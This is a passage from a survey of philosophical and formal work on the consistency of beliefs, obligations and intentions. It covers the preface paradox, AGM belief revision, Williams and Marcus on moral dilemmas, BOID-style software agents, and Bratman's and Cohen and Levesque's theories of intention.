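The preface paradox is harder for this view. Its defenders can say that the author should have a high credence that her book contains an error without believing that it does, because without the threshold a high credence does not amount to a belief. But Easwaran's author knows that every earlier book on her subject contained false claims. If that isn't enough evidence to believe that hers does too, it is unclear why her notes are enough to believe what she wrote about some minor treaty.

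### Letting rational beliefs be inconsistent

David Christensen argued in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that logic governs credences, through the laws of probability, and that outright beliefs need not be consistent or closed under logical consequence. On his view, the author in the preface paradox can have credences that obey those laws, and her beliefs are inconsistent only because we have sorted her credences into beliefs and non-beliefs.

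Easwaran and Branden Fitelson reached a similar conclusion by extending Joyce's accuracy argument from credences to outright beliefs. Suppose each true belief earns *R* points, each false belief loses *W* points, and having no belief scores nothing. If *W* is greater than *R*, anyone who believes both *p* and not-*p* loses points on the pair whatever the truth is, and would do better by believing neither. Easwaran also derived a limited form of closure. If *p* entails *q* and someone believes *p* but not *q*, replacing her belief in *p* with a belief in *q* would raise her score if *q* is true and *p* is false, and would leave it unchanged in every other case.

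The scoring does not support full consistency. If a true belief scores *R* and a false one scores −*W*, a belief with probability *x* has an expected score of *xR* − (1 − *x*)*W*, which is above zero when *x* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). This gives the threshold a rationale, because it depends on how bad a false belief is relative to how good a true one is. If a false belief is 99 times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 0.99.

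Kyburg's lottery, which has 1,000 tickets and one winner, is an example. Let *R*, the reward for a true belief, be 1, and let *W*, the penalty for a false one, be 99. A person who believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win, has 1,000 true beliefs and one false one, so she scores 901 whichever ticket wins. She could make these beliefs consistent by dropping the one about ticket 1. She would then score 1,000 if ticket 1 won and 900 if it did not, so her expected score would fall to 900.1.

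Easwaran calls a set of beliefs strongly coherent if no alternative set would do at least as well in every situation and better in some. Suppose someone believes exactly the propositions whose probability is above the threshold, on some assignment that gives every situation a probability above zero. Then no other set of beliefs has a higher expected score on that assignment. An alternative that did at least as well in every situation and better in some would have a higher expected score, so no such alternative exists. The beliefs are therefore strongly coherent, even if they are inconsistent.

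This result doesn't justify the cook's inconsistent beliefs. If a person believes only what has a probability above 0.99, then any hundred of her beliefs are consistent with one another. Each has less than a 0.01 chance of being false, so those chances add up to less than 1, which leaves some chance that all hundred are true. An inconsistent set has to be large for all its members to have probabilities above a high threshold, and the cook has only three beliefs.

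However, the scoring rule counts each belief separately and gives no extra credit for a set that is true as a whole, and some beliefs are useful only together. If a mathematician is 99 percent sure of each of the hundred steps in a proof, she should not yet rely on the theorem. Defenders of consistency take such cases to show that people need beliefs they can combine as premises. Christensen can answer that the mathematician can already use her credences to work out how the risk of error builds up over a long argument, whereas agglomeration would hide that risk. As far as I can tell, neither side has a reply the other must accept, so the dispute depends on whether beliefs are meant to record what is probably true or to supply premises.

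### Harman on clutter and reasoning

Gilbert Harman raised a different objection to closure. Anyone who believes that it is raining would also have to believe that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, that it is raining or Napoleon was a dentist, and so on without end. Harman held that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", because people have limited time and memory. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) disputes that principle. Even without it, closure would require infinitely many beliefs, which people could hold only if most were implicit. Harman accepted that implicit beliefs cause no clutter and applied his principle to explicit beliefs.

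Harman's (1984) larger point was that logic is not a theory of reasoning. Modus ponens is the principle that *p* and "if *p* then *q*" together entail *q*. Harman agreed that it has no exceptions, but denied that people should always infer *q* when they believe both premises. Sometimes *q* is absurd, and the right response is to give up *p* or the conditional. By logic, "*p*", "if *p* then *q*" and "not-*q*" cannot all be true, but logic does not determine which of them a person should abandon.

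Harman thought that even the rule "Avoid inconsistency!" has exceptions. A person who discovers a contradiction among her beliefs may lack the time or ability to find its source, and it can be reasonable for her to keep those beliefs in the meantime. Harman's *Change in View* (1986) replaces closure with a weaker link between logic and reasoning, the Principle of Immediate Implication, which holds that if a person's beliefs immediately imply something, that can be a reason for her to believe it.

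### The AGM theory of belief revision

A theory of reasoning in Harman's sense has to cover how beliefs change over time. The best-known formal theory of such change is AGM, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in their 1985 paper *On the logic of theory change*. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied how legislators amend legal codes, while Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences. Computer scientists took an interest in the theory because they needed procedures for updating databases.

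AGM represents a person's beliefs by a belief set *K*, which contains every sentence that follows from it. This is the same idealization as in doxastic logic. Cn(*A*) stands for everything that follows logically from a set of sentences *A*. There are three ways to change *K*:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and removes nothing. The result is Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}), which is everything that follows from the old beliefs together with *p*.
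- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p*, along with enough other beliefs that *p* no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations: *K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*. The person first stops believing not-*p* and then adds *p*. The theory's six basic postulates for revision are as follows.

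| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them. |
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* | The person believes the new information. |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | She adopts nothing that does not follow from her old beliefs together with *p*. |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If *p* does not conflict with her old beliefs, she keeps them all and adds *p*. |
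| Consistency | *K* ∗ *p* is consistent if *p* is consistent | She ends up with consistent beliefs unless the information contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | If *p* ↔ *q* ∈ Cn(∅), then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* | Logically equivalent pieces of information have the same effect. |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, success is the most controversial of the six. A person may reasonably find a claim so implausible that nothing could bring her to believe it, and logicians have developed variants of the theory in which she can reject new information.

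Suppose Dora believes that the café is open (*p*) and that if it is open, its lights are on (if *p* then *q*). She therefore believes that its lights are on (*q*). She walks past and sees that they are off. To stop believing *q*, she has to give up *p*, the conditional, or both. She then adds not-*q*, and there are three possible results:

- If she keeps the conditional, she concludes that the café is closed.
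- If she keeps *p*, she concludes that the café is open with its lights off.
- If she keeps neither, she believes that the lights are off and has no view about whether the café is open.

All three results satisfy the postulates. Inclusion and vacuity are mainly what preserves old beliefs, but they have no effect here. Vacuity applies only when the new information is compatible with what Dora believed. Inclusion limits her revised beliefs to what follows from her old beliefs and the new one together, and since these are inconsistent, everything follows from them. The postulates would even allow her to give up all her other beliefs, including where her sister lives, and keep only not-*q* and its consequences. Logicians have proposed further postulates to protect beliefs that are irrelevant to the new information.

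### What decides which belief goes

Gärdenfors proposed that people should give up their least entrenched beliefs, meaning those least useful in inquiry and deliberation. Laws of nature explain a great deal, so they usually outrank single facts. If Dora has seen the café lit up on every working day for years, and only assumed that it was open today, she should conclude that it is closed. But if a friend has just called her from a table inside, she should conclude that the café is open in the dark. AGM requires an orderly ranking but does not supply one. Dora has to base the ranking on her evidence, which is a matter of substantive rationality.

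Two people can therefore have all the same beliefs and rightly revise them in different ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe has separate grounds for each belief. Bob expects Ms. Smith to vote for the subsidy because he believes she will do so if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

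A belief base records this difference by listing only the beliefs a person holds independently, not those she derives from them. It also avoids a problem with AGM's recovery postulate, *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*. Under this postulate, if a person gives up a belief and then regains it, all her old beliefs return with it. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. A reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, she must again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, even though her only source for this was the novel.

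Belief bases can also represent Makinson's author, who believes each claim in her book but writes in the preface that at least one of them is false. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set in AGM contains every sentence in the language, and she would have to believe all of them. A belief base can contain her claims and the statement in her preface without containing everything that follows from them, and different inconsistent bases remain distinct.

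### Revising more than once

The AGM postulates relate a person's beliefs before she receives a piece of information to her beliefs afterward, so they constrain her across time, which consistency alone does not do. They do not cover forgetting, because a person who forgets something has not received any information. Unlike conditionalization, they apply when someone learns something to which she had given a credence of zero.

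The basic theory covers only one change at a time. To handle a series of changes, it needs rules for how the ranking of beliefs should change, and Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl published an influential set in 1997. One of their rules is that if *q* contradicts *p*, then learning *p* and then *q* should leave a person with the same beliefs as learning *q* alone. Suppose a neighbour tells Dora that the café has a new owner and a new menu, and she then sees that the menu is the old one. What she sees contradicts the neighbour's report, taken as a single piece of information. By the rule, Dora should believe what she would have believed if the neighbour had told her nothing, so she should stop believing that the café has a new owner. But the neighbour's mistake about the menu may be no reason to doubt the claim about the owner. Logicians still disagree widely about which rules for repeated revision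 are right.

### Whether consistency can be justified

AGM assumes, without explanation, that people should restore consistency. Easwaran uses a scoring argument to explain what is wrong with believing both *p* and not-*p*. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has objected that consistent beliefs can all be false, so making one's beliefs consistent need not bring them closer to the truth.

Both points can be correct, because the scoring argument counts against inconsistent pairs of beliefs without counting in favour of every consistent set. Suppose someone believes that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails. She has a reason to give up this pair of beliefs, because she would do better with no belief about the coin. It does not follow that she has a reason to adopt each consistent alternative, such as believing without evidence that it landed heads.

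*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, forthcoming in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, adds that agents with limited powers often have to choose between accuracy and coherence, partly because they do well to use a variety of strategies. For example, a driver might estimate distances in town from landmarks and distances in the country from travel times. Each method may be the better one where she uses it, but her estimates may not add up when a journey includes both town and country. She could make them agree by using one method everywhere, but many would then be less accurate.

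## Conflicting obligations, values and desires, from 1965

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965, reprinted in *Problems of the Self*), Bernard Williams asked whether a person's obligations must be consistent with one another, as her beliefs must. He concluded that conflicting obligations are more like conflicting desires than conflicting beliefs. A person can face two conflicting obligations, act on one, and still be right that the other applied to her.

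### How desires and obligations survive a conflict

Williams considered beliefs that clash because of some further fact, rather than beliefs that contradict each other outright. Someone might believe that a certain man became a British minister in October 1964 and also that he was a Conservative. The two beliefs are consistent, but they cannot both be true, because none of the ministers who took office that month was a Conservative. Desires usually clash in this way too. A thirsty, lazy man's desires for a drink and to stay in his chair conflict only because the drinks are out of reach.

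When a person notices that two of her beliefs conflict, at least one of them tends to weaken, because to believe something is to take it to be true. But a thirsty man who wants to stay in his chair does not become less thirsty when he remembers that the drinks are in the kitchen. If he stays, he may regret missing the drink. People can also regret losing a belief, as a father does when he finally accepts that his son did not survive a shipwreck. Williams attributes this regret to the father's wish that the belief were true, whereas the thirsty man's desire for a drink is enough to explain his regret at missing it.

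Obligations resemble desires in both respects. In Greek legend, the commander Agamemnon had to sacrifice his daughter before his fleet could sail to Troy. Noticing the conflict did not weaken his duty to her or to the expedition. Williams thought it would be glib to call Agamemnon irrational for lying awake afterwards, even if he had decided that the expedition mattered more. In less terrible cases, an unmet obligation can affect what a person does later. For example, someone who breaks a promise for a good reason may try to make it up to the friend she let down.

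Williams denied that such regret is only natural distress at having caused pain, since a person can regret breaking a promise even when she would have had no reason for distress apart from the promise itself. Fives (2024) objects that Williams still has to explain why anyone *should* regret not acting on a reason that a stronger reason has defeated. Regret alone is weak evidence of an unmet obligation, since people also feel terrible about harm they caused purely by accident. What a person owes afterwards is better evidence. If I break a promise to meet a friend for lunch because I drove an injured stranger to hospital, I owe my friend an explanation, which I would not owe if the promise had lapsed.

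Williams also distinguished obligations from desires. A person tired of frustration can try to want less, which may impoverish her life but is not inconsistent. She cannot escape moral conflict in the same way while still believing that the obligations are real, because an obligation is something she must not ignore.

### The argument that dilemmas are impossible

A moral dilemma is a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at the same time at a gym far away.

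Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, writes O*a* for "the agent ought to do *a*". Let *a* be going to the airport at seven and *b* be going to the gym at seven. Williams set out the argument in five steps:

1. O*a*.
2. O*b*.
3. Mary cannot do both *a* and *b*.
4. O(*a* and *b*). This follows from 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
5. It is not the case that O(*a* and *b*). This follows from 3 and the principle that "ought" implies "can".

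Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. Step 4 is automatic in standard deontic logic, because that logic treats obligations much as Hintikka treated beliefs. On this approach, Mary ought to do whatever she does in every ideal world, meaning every world in which she does all that she should. If she goes to the airport in all of these worlds and to the gym in all of them, she does both in all of them.

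McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, describes three ways to avoid the contradiction: deny that there are moral dilemmas, reject the principle that "ought" implies "can", or reject agglomeration.

Philosophers who deny that there are dilemmas reject step 1 or step 2. W. D. Ross held that Mary has two *prima facie* obligations, which are claims on her that other claims can outweigh, and that at most one of them is her actual obligation. R. M. Hare thought she should revise her principles, perhaps by adding an exception for promises that collide. Williams objected that, on Hare's view, she would face no conflict if the same situation arose again. But she might learn to avoid such situations because she has found that both obligations apply in them. In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) argues that when neither claim is stronger, the person's only obligation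 is to satisfy one or the other. Mary would then meet her obligation by going to either place.

Others reject the principle that "ought" implies "can". Beirlaen discusses Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's objection that the principle would let people escape their obligations by making themselves unable to meet them. Suppose Mary has promised to be at the gym by seven, but at six she boards a train that makes this impossible. She does not seem to have freed herself from her promise. A defender of the principle can answer that, once she is on the train, it is still true that she *ought to have gone* to the gym, and this is enough to justify blaming her.

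Williams rejected agglomeration. He pointed out that it fails for wanting, since Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. In his view, Mary can do each of the two things and thinks she ought to do each, but she does not think she ought to do both.

But ordinary reasoning often needs agglomeration. In an example that Beirlaen takes from the philosopher John Horty, the law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and his pacifism requires him not to fight. He should conclude that he ought to perform the alternative service. He must first use agglomeration to combine the two obligations into one, to fight or serve and also not to fight, and can then infer that he ought to serve.

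Beirlaen therefore proposes that two obligations combine only if the agent can fulfil both. Under this restriction, Smith can reach his conclusion but Mary cannot derive step 4. However, Beirlaen's proof also uses an inheritance rule, which says that if a person ought to do something, they ought to do whatever logically follows from it. "Mary goes to the airport or robs a bank" follows from "Mary goes to the airport", so by inheritance she ought to do one or the other. She could fulfil both this obligation and her obligation to go to the gym by robbing a bank and then going to the gym, so the restricted rule combines them. Mary then has an obligation that she can fulfil only by robbing a bank. To avoid this, the logic would need to restrict inheritance as well.

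Rejecting agglomeration may not be enough to defend the possibility of dilemmas. Suppose Mary ought to go to the gym and ought to go to the airport, but going to the airport would prevent her from going to the gym. Then perhaps she also ought not to go to the airport, so she is both required to go there and required not to. Williams replied that the principle behind this step is doubtful and that the argument obscures the source of the conflict, which is the distance between the two places. Brink argues from principles more secure than agglomeration that dilemmas lead to further contradictions.

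Part of the disagreement is about the word "ought". Brink defines a dilemma as a conflict between obligations *all things considered*. Williams distinguished the "ought" of a particular obligation from the "ought" in "What ought I to do?", which asks for a decision. If Mary asks a friend that question, "both" does not answer it. He can tell her to go to the airport without denying that she made a promise to someone at the gym. We can therefore accept agglomeration for final verdicts and reject it for the separate obligations that arise from promises and family ties. The enkratic requirement concerns only verdicts, so Mary does not violate it if she judges that she ought, all things considered, to go to the airport, and she intends to go.

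### Marcus's test for rules

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a moral code can lead someone into a dilemma and still be consistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there.

Suppose Mary had instead promised to meet a friend whose plane was due at four and to be at the gym at seven. The plane is three hours late, so she must break one promise. But in another possible world the plane lands on time and she keeps both. If nobody's promises conflict in that world, people there can always obey the rule "Keep your promises", so the rule is consistent. Greenspan (1983) recounts Marcus's view using the example of a doctor who ought to save each of two patients but cannot save both. The doctor's rules are also consistent, because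 there are worlds in which no two patients need him at once.

Williams mentioned a case that fails the test, though he doubted that it raised interesting questions of its own. A man thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport and that he ought to go foxhunting. Since foxhunting is a blood sport, he cannot obey both principles in any world.

Marcus's test is an early form of joint satisfiability, applied to rules instead of attitudes. Williams had already described a similar test for commands, in which two commands are inconsistent if it is impossible to obey both. General accounts of coherence later extended joint satisfiability to attitudes, but they had to explain why people can blamelessly have conflicting desires.

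The test is easy to pass. The rules "Return every book you borrow" and "Never return a book you borrowed on a Tuesday" pass it because there are possible worlds in which nobody borrows a book on a Tuesday, even though anyone who does has to break one of the rules. A stricter test would require that a person who had obeyed all the rules so far could never be forced to break one. The two rules about books fail this test, but so does "Keep your promises", because Mary did nothing wrong before the plane was delayed. To pass, a moral code would have to provide for every kind of bad luck.

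Mary's rule is consistent by Marcus's definition, but the five steps of the argument against dilemmas concern what she ought to do in the actual world, where the plane is late. The contradiction still follows for anyone who accepts both agglomeration and "ought implies can", so a defender of dilemmas has to reject or restrict one of them.

Marcus also thought people should arrange their lives and institutions to make dilemmas less likely. A hospital could put a second doctor on call, and Mary could leave more time between appointments. This advice applies across time, since people have to act on it before a conflict arises.

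### When an agent's values are compatible

An agent's obligations, values and aims are normatively compatible if she can honour them all together, and whether she can depends on which possibilities we count. The foxhunter's principles are incompatible even if we count every possible world. Mary's promises are compatible if we count every possible world, but not if we count only what she can do from where she is now.

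The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a well-known conflict of values that depends on circumstances. One of Jean-Paul Sartre's students wanted to help defeat an unjust aggressor, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation. In peacetime he could have been both a devoted son and an opponent of aggression. The war prevented him from acting fully on both values, but it gave him no reason to think either was mistaken. The foxhunter, by contrast, has to give up one of his principles whatever his circumstances.

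Other values come in degrees, so a person can trade them off. Suppose a woman has ten free hours each weekend and values both time with her children and volunteering. If she thinks she owes at least six hours to her children and three to volunteering, her values are compatible and she can spend the remaining hour on either. If she thinks she owes six hours to each, she will violate one of her values every weekend. If she has no minimum for either and thinks more of each is better, she has to decide how to divide her time, but giving up an hour of one for an hour of the other violates neither value.

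Having two values that he cannot both act on does not by itself make Sartre's student incoherent. Like the party guest, he would be incoherent if he intended both to leave and to stay.

### Software agents with obligations

Software agents also need a way to settle such conflicts, because a program must arrive at goals it can act on. In *The BOID architecture* (2001), Broersen, Dastani and colleagues proposed a design with separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains conditional rules, such as "if it is raining, take an umbrella", and the designer ranks the rules by priority.

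The program starts with its observations. It finds the rules whose conditions are met and whose conclusions are consistent with what it has accepted so far, applies the one with the highest priority, and adds the conclusion. It then checks all the rules again, because the new conclusion may trigger others. When no rule adds anything new, the program passes the result to a planner. Because conclusions feed back into all four components, the program can consider an action's effects before committing to it.

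The man who wants to get his sister's medicine tonight without spending money has an obligation not to steal. He believes that if he gets the medicine without stealing, he will have to pay, and that if he gets it without paying, he will have to steal. If beliefs have the highest priority and intentions come next, the result depends on whether obligations come before desires.

| Step | Obligations before desires | Desires before obligations |
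|---|---|---|
| 1. Intention | Get the medicine | Get the medicine |
| 2. Next rule | Do not steal | Do not pay |
| 3. Belief | So he will pay | So he will steal |
| 4. Blocked rule | The desire not to pay | The obligation not to steal |

Both results are consistent, so consistency alone cannot determine whether the man should pay or steal. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) classifies agents by how they resolve conflicts. An agent that puts obligations before desires is *social*, and one that puts desires first is *selfish*. The designer needs moral reasons to choose between the two types.

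The selfish agent keeps the obligation it overrides among its rules, but the result passed to the planner leaves that obligation out. The agent would therefore not plan to apologise or pay the pharmacy later unless the designer added rules for making amends. Williams made a similar complaint about moral theories that drop an obligation once a person has decided not to act on it.

Joseph (2011), in *Coherence-Based Computational Agency*, selects goals and norms by calculating coherence. Following the philosopher Paul Thagard, Joseph treats coherence as satisfying the constraints between items of information as far as possible. A graph links pairs of items with weights between -1 and 1, positive if the items support each other and negative if they conflict. The program divides the items into accepted and rejected. A positive link is satisfied if both its items are on the same side, and a negative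 link if they are on opposite sides. The score of a division is the total absolute weight of the satisfied links divided by the number of links in the graph. The graph's coherence is the highest score of any division.

Suppose a gardening program has a belief that the reservoir is low and a goal of keeping the lawn green, and is considering a norm against watering. The belief supports the norm with a weight of 0.8, and the goal conflicts with it with a weight of -0.6. If the program accepts all three, it satisfies only the positive link and scores 0.8/2 = 0.4. If it rejects only the norm, it satisfies only the negative link and scores 0.6/2 = 0.3. If it rejects only the goal, it satisfies both links and scores 1.4/2 = 0.7.

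The program would score the same 0.7 if it accepted the goal and rejected the belief and the norm, because swapping the accepted and rejected items doesn't change which links are satisfied. It needs evidence about the reservoir to choose between these options. In other cases, accepting a norm makes an agent less coherent. In one of Joseph's examples, it lowers coherence from 0.32 to 0.225.

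## Intentions and plans, from 1976

Williams's thirsty man can want a drink and want to stay in his chair without being at fault, even though he knows he cannot have both, but he would be irrational if he *intended* both. In the 1970s many philosophers thought an intention was just a combination of desires and beliefs, which made it hard to explain why the requirements on intentions are stricter than those on desires.

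Gilbert Harman gave one explanation in *Practical Reasoning* (1976). He held that anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it. If the thirsty man intended to fetch a drink and to stay put, he would believe he was going to do both while knowing he could not. His intentions would be at fault because the beliefs that came with them were inconsistent.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, doubts that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. He might intend to stop at a bookstore on his way home, knowing that once he is on his bike he often rides past it absent-mindedly. He then believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't.

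Suppose an intention requires only the belief that one will probably succeed. A cyclist thinks she has a 60 percent chance of remembering the bookstore and, independently, a 60 percent chance of remembering the pharmacy. By her estimates, she has a 36 percent chance of remembering both, so she could intend each stop but could not intend to make both. Bratman rejects this result because people form intentions largely to combine them into larger plans.

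### What intentions do

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains the demands on intentions by the role intentions play in planning. People settle some questions in advance because they have little time to think when it is time to act, and because they need to coordinate what they do on different days and with one another.

Suppose Nadia decides on Monday to take the train to Leeds on Friday. She had equally good reasons to drive, so her desires and beliefs did not favour the train. Now that she has decided, she can stop comparing the two. Her intention also filters out incompatible options. When a friend suggests lunch in London on Friday, she declines without reconsidering whether to go to Leeds. She also has to work out the means, such as buying a ticket and finding someone to feed her cat.

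If Nadia merely wanted to go to Leeds, she could still agree to the lunch and would not need to make arrangements for the cat. Her plan is also partial, since she can wait until Thursday to choose a train. But her sister can already arrange to meet her in Leeds, because Nadia has decided to go.

### Weak and strong consistency

A person cannot coordinate her activities with a plan that she could never carry out. Bratman distinguishes two forms of consistency that intentions may have:

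- Intentions are *weakly consistent* if they could all belong to one plan that is consistent in itself, meaning that it is possible to carry out the whole plan.
- Intentions are *strongly consistent*, relative to the person's beliefs, if it is possible to carry out the whole plan while those beliefs are true.

If Nadia intends to go to Leeds on Friday and also to stay at home all that day, her intentions fail even the weak test. The woman who plans to be at a family lunch until one and at a meeting three hours' drive away at two passes the weak test, but she fails the strong one if she knows how long the drive takes.

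Bratman holds that rationality demands strong consistency, other things being equal. This demand is called intention consistency when it applies to a pair of intentions, and intention-belief consistency when it applies to a single intention. The absent-minded cyclist does not violate intention-belief consistency. The demand does not apply to desires, because people do not build plans directly from them.

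### The linked video games

Bratman used the demand for strong consistency to argue against what he called the Simple View, the view that a person does something intentionally only if she intends to do it. He argued from an example, which he built up in stages.

A player tries to hit a target in a difficult video game. She doubts she will succeed, but she is skilled, and she hits it in just the way she was trying to. She seems to hit it intentionally. She then plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits the first target but misses the second. She still seems to hit the first one intentionally.

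In the last stage, the player knows that the games are linked. She can win a reward by hitting either target, but if she is about to hit both at once, the machines shut down. She may still do best to try for both. If she has a 30 percent chance of hitting each target and the attempts are independent, her chance of hitting exactly one is 42 percent.

If she hits the first target, the Simple View implies that she intended to hit it. She was trying just as hard to hit the second, so she must have intended to hit that too. But she knew that she could not hit both, so these intentions would not be strongly consistent and she would be irrational. Since her strategy is perfectly sensible, Bratman concludes that she did not intend to hit either target. She may have intended only to try to hit each. A person can therefore aim at something, and achieve it intentionally, without intending it.

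A defender of the Simple View might say that the player intentionally hits only "one of the two targets", which she could intend without inconsistency. Bratman answers that she watches each target separately, adjusts her aim to it, and stops when she sees that she has hit that particular one. She is unlike someone who fires at a single target whose label is on the back, and who therefore doesn't know whether it is the first or the second.

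One could also accept that the player intends to hit both targets and treat the case as an exception to strong consistency. But her attitude to the first target does not play the full role of an intention. It guides her actions, but it does not lead her to rule out shooting at the second target, whereas Nadia's intention to go to Leeds led her to rule out lunch in London.

### A preface paradox for intentions

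The player has only two targets, but someone with many plans can reasonably expect some of them to fail, much as Makinson's author expects some of her claims to be false. Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, describes Susan, who wants to see 20 cathedrals on a trip to Europe. She works out how and when to get to each one, then discovers she can afford only 19 tickets. But she is quite sure that a strike or a special event will keep her out of at least one cathedral, so she keeps her plan to visit each one and also intends to skip at least one.

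Susan can make any 19 of her 20 intended visits, so no two of them conflict. But she knows she cannot make all 20, so her intentions are not strongly consistent. If intentions agglomerate, she must also intend to make all 20, which contradicts her intention to skip at least one. Goldstein thinks that she is rational and that agglomeration fails for intentions.

In Goldstein's other case, Sam makes 100 New Year's resolutions after careful research. An all-knowing demon assures her that at least one would turn out terribly, and offers to thwart a bad one without telling her which. Sam accepts. She has good grounds for each resolution, but she now intends to leave at least one undone. She has enough money here, and could do all 100 things if the demon left her alone. She rejects doing all of them because she believes that would be worse than leaving something out.

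Bratman's treatment of the video games suggests that Susan intends only to *try* to visit each cathedral. Goldstein finds this less plausible as the number of plans grows. On this view, if someone learned that she could not carry out all her intentions together, it would follow that she had never really intended any of them.

Goldstein proposes instead that intentions come in degrees that obey the laws of probability. How strongly someone intends an action depends on how strongly she is disposed to do it, to look for means to it, and not to reconsider the decision. We can measure the first disposition by the share of relevant cases in which she would do the action. Suppose Susan would always visit exactly 19 of 20 cathedrals, and would miss each one equally often. She would visit any given cathedral in 95 percent of cases, but would never visit all 20. If intending requires a degree of at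 least 0.9, and we count only her disposition to act, she intends each visit and also intends to miss at least one.

A less radical description is that Susan perhaps intends to visit each cathedral *if it is open and she can still pay*. Bratman counts a conditional intention as realized when its condition is not met, so on this reading she can realize all 20 intentions together. If nothing closed, she would presumably arrive at the last cathedral, find that she had no money, and leave without thinking that she had abandoned a plan. Sam's resolutions could likewise be conditional on the demon's not interfering. But this reply implies that many ordinary intentions have unstated conditions, since hardly anyone expects all her plans to work.

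### Persistent goals

Bratman's theory influenced computer scientists, who wanted to specify exactly when an agent may give up a goal. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, defined intention using the idea of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if she meets three conditions:

- She has chosen that *p* will be true later.
- She believes that *p* is not true now.
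- Before she gives up this choice, she will come to believe either that *p* is true or that it will never be true.

To *intend* an action, an agent must have the persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that she was about to do it. The requirement about belief deals with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him becomes so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The man has killed his uncle but has not done what he intended, because he did not believe at that moment that he was about to kill him.

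On this definition, an agent may not drop a persistent goal just because she no longer has a reason for it. Suppose Nadia intends to put up a shelf for her flatmate's books, and the flatmate then moves out. The shelf is neither up nor impossible to put up, so the basic definition requires her to keep the goal. Cohen and Levesque therefore add goals that depend on other beliefs or goals. Nadia can then drop her goal once she believes that nobody needs the shelf.

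*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005) recounts a stranger consequence, which the computer scientist Munindar Singh found in 1992. Suppose an agent has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Cohen and Levesque assumed that nobody keeps a goal forever, so she must eventually drop it. Before she does, she must come to believe either that Kohl is on the summit or that he never will be. If she never rules out his getting there, she must come to believe that he is there. If she is also never wrong about whether he is there, Kohl will eventually reach the summit, even if neither of them does anything to get him there.

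Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper with the same title, retain the assumption that agents do not keep goals forever and add the assumption that they do not procrastinate forever. Unless an agent gives up her goal as impossible, she must eventually form a plan that she believes will achieve the goal and start carrying out that plan. The agent in Singh's example would have to act on her goal, so the theory no longer implies that Kohl will reach the summit without any effort from her.

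They also require an agent to intend each action for the sake of some outcome. Without this requirement, a farmer who has just planted alfalfa could not intend to plant it again, because he would already believe that he had planted it. He can intend a second planting if he wants a new harvest from it.

### Side effects

Suppose Nadia intends to drill holes for her shelf and believes the noise will wake the baby next door. We would naturally say that she intends to drill but not to wake the baby. She must intend the necessary means to her end, such as buying a drill bit, but she need not intend every result she expects. In *A question-sensitive theory of intention*, Beddor and Goldstein (2023) explain this difference by treating what a person intends as relative to a question.

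Cohen and Levesque explain it by persistence. In their theory, an agent who chooses an outcome also chooses whatever she believes will come with it, so Nadia has chosen a future in which the baby wakes. But if her drill breaks and she gives up on the shelf, she will not look for another way to wake him. She has dropped that outcome without believing that he is awake or that he will never wake, so waking him was not a persistent goal. Nor was it one if she drills the holes, the baby sleeps through it, and she doesn't try again to wake him.

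This does not cover every case, as Creel notes and Cohen and Levesque themselves admitted. Suppose the drilling goes as planned, and Nadia never doubts that it will wake the baby. She chooses a future in which he wakes, believes he is asleep now, and keeps to her choice until she believes he is awake. She therefore meets all three conditions for the persistent goal of waking him. The definition depends only on what actually happens, but we deny that she intends to wake the baby because of what she *would* do if the drill broke.

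Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a competing logic in 1991, as part of the work on programs with beliefs, desires and intentions. Bratman's asymmetry thesis is the claim that it is irrational to intend something while believing one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing one will do it. According to *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, their logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of this thesis.

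### Dropping an intention for no reason

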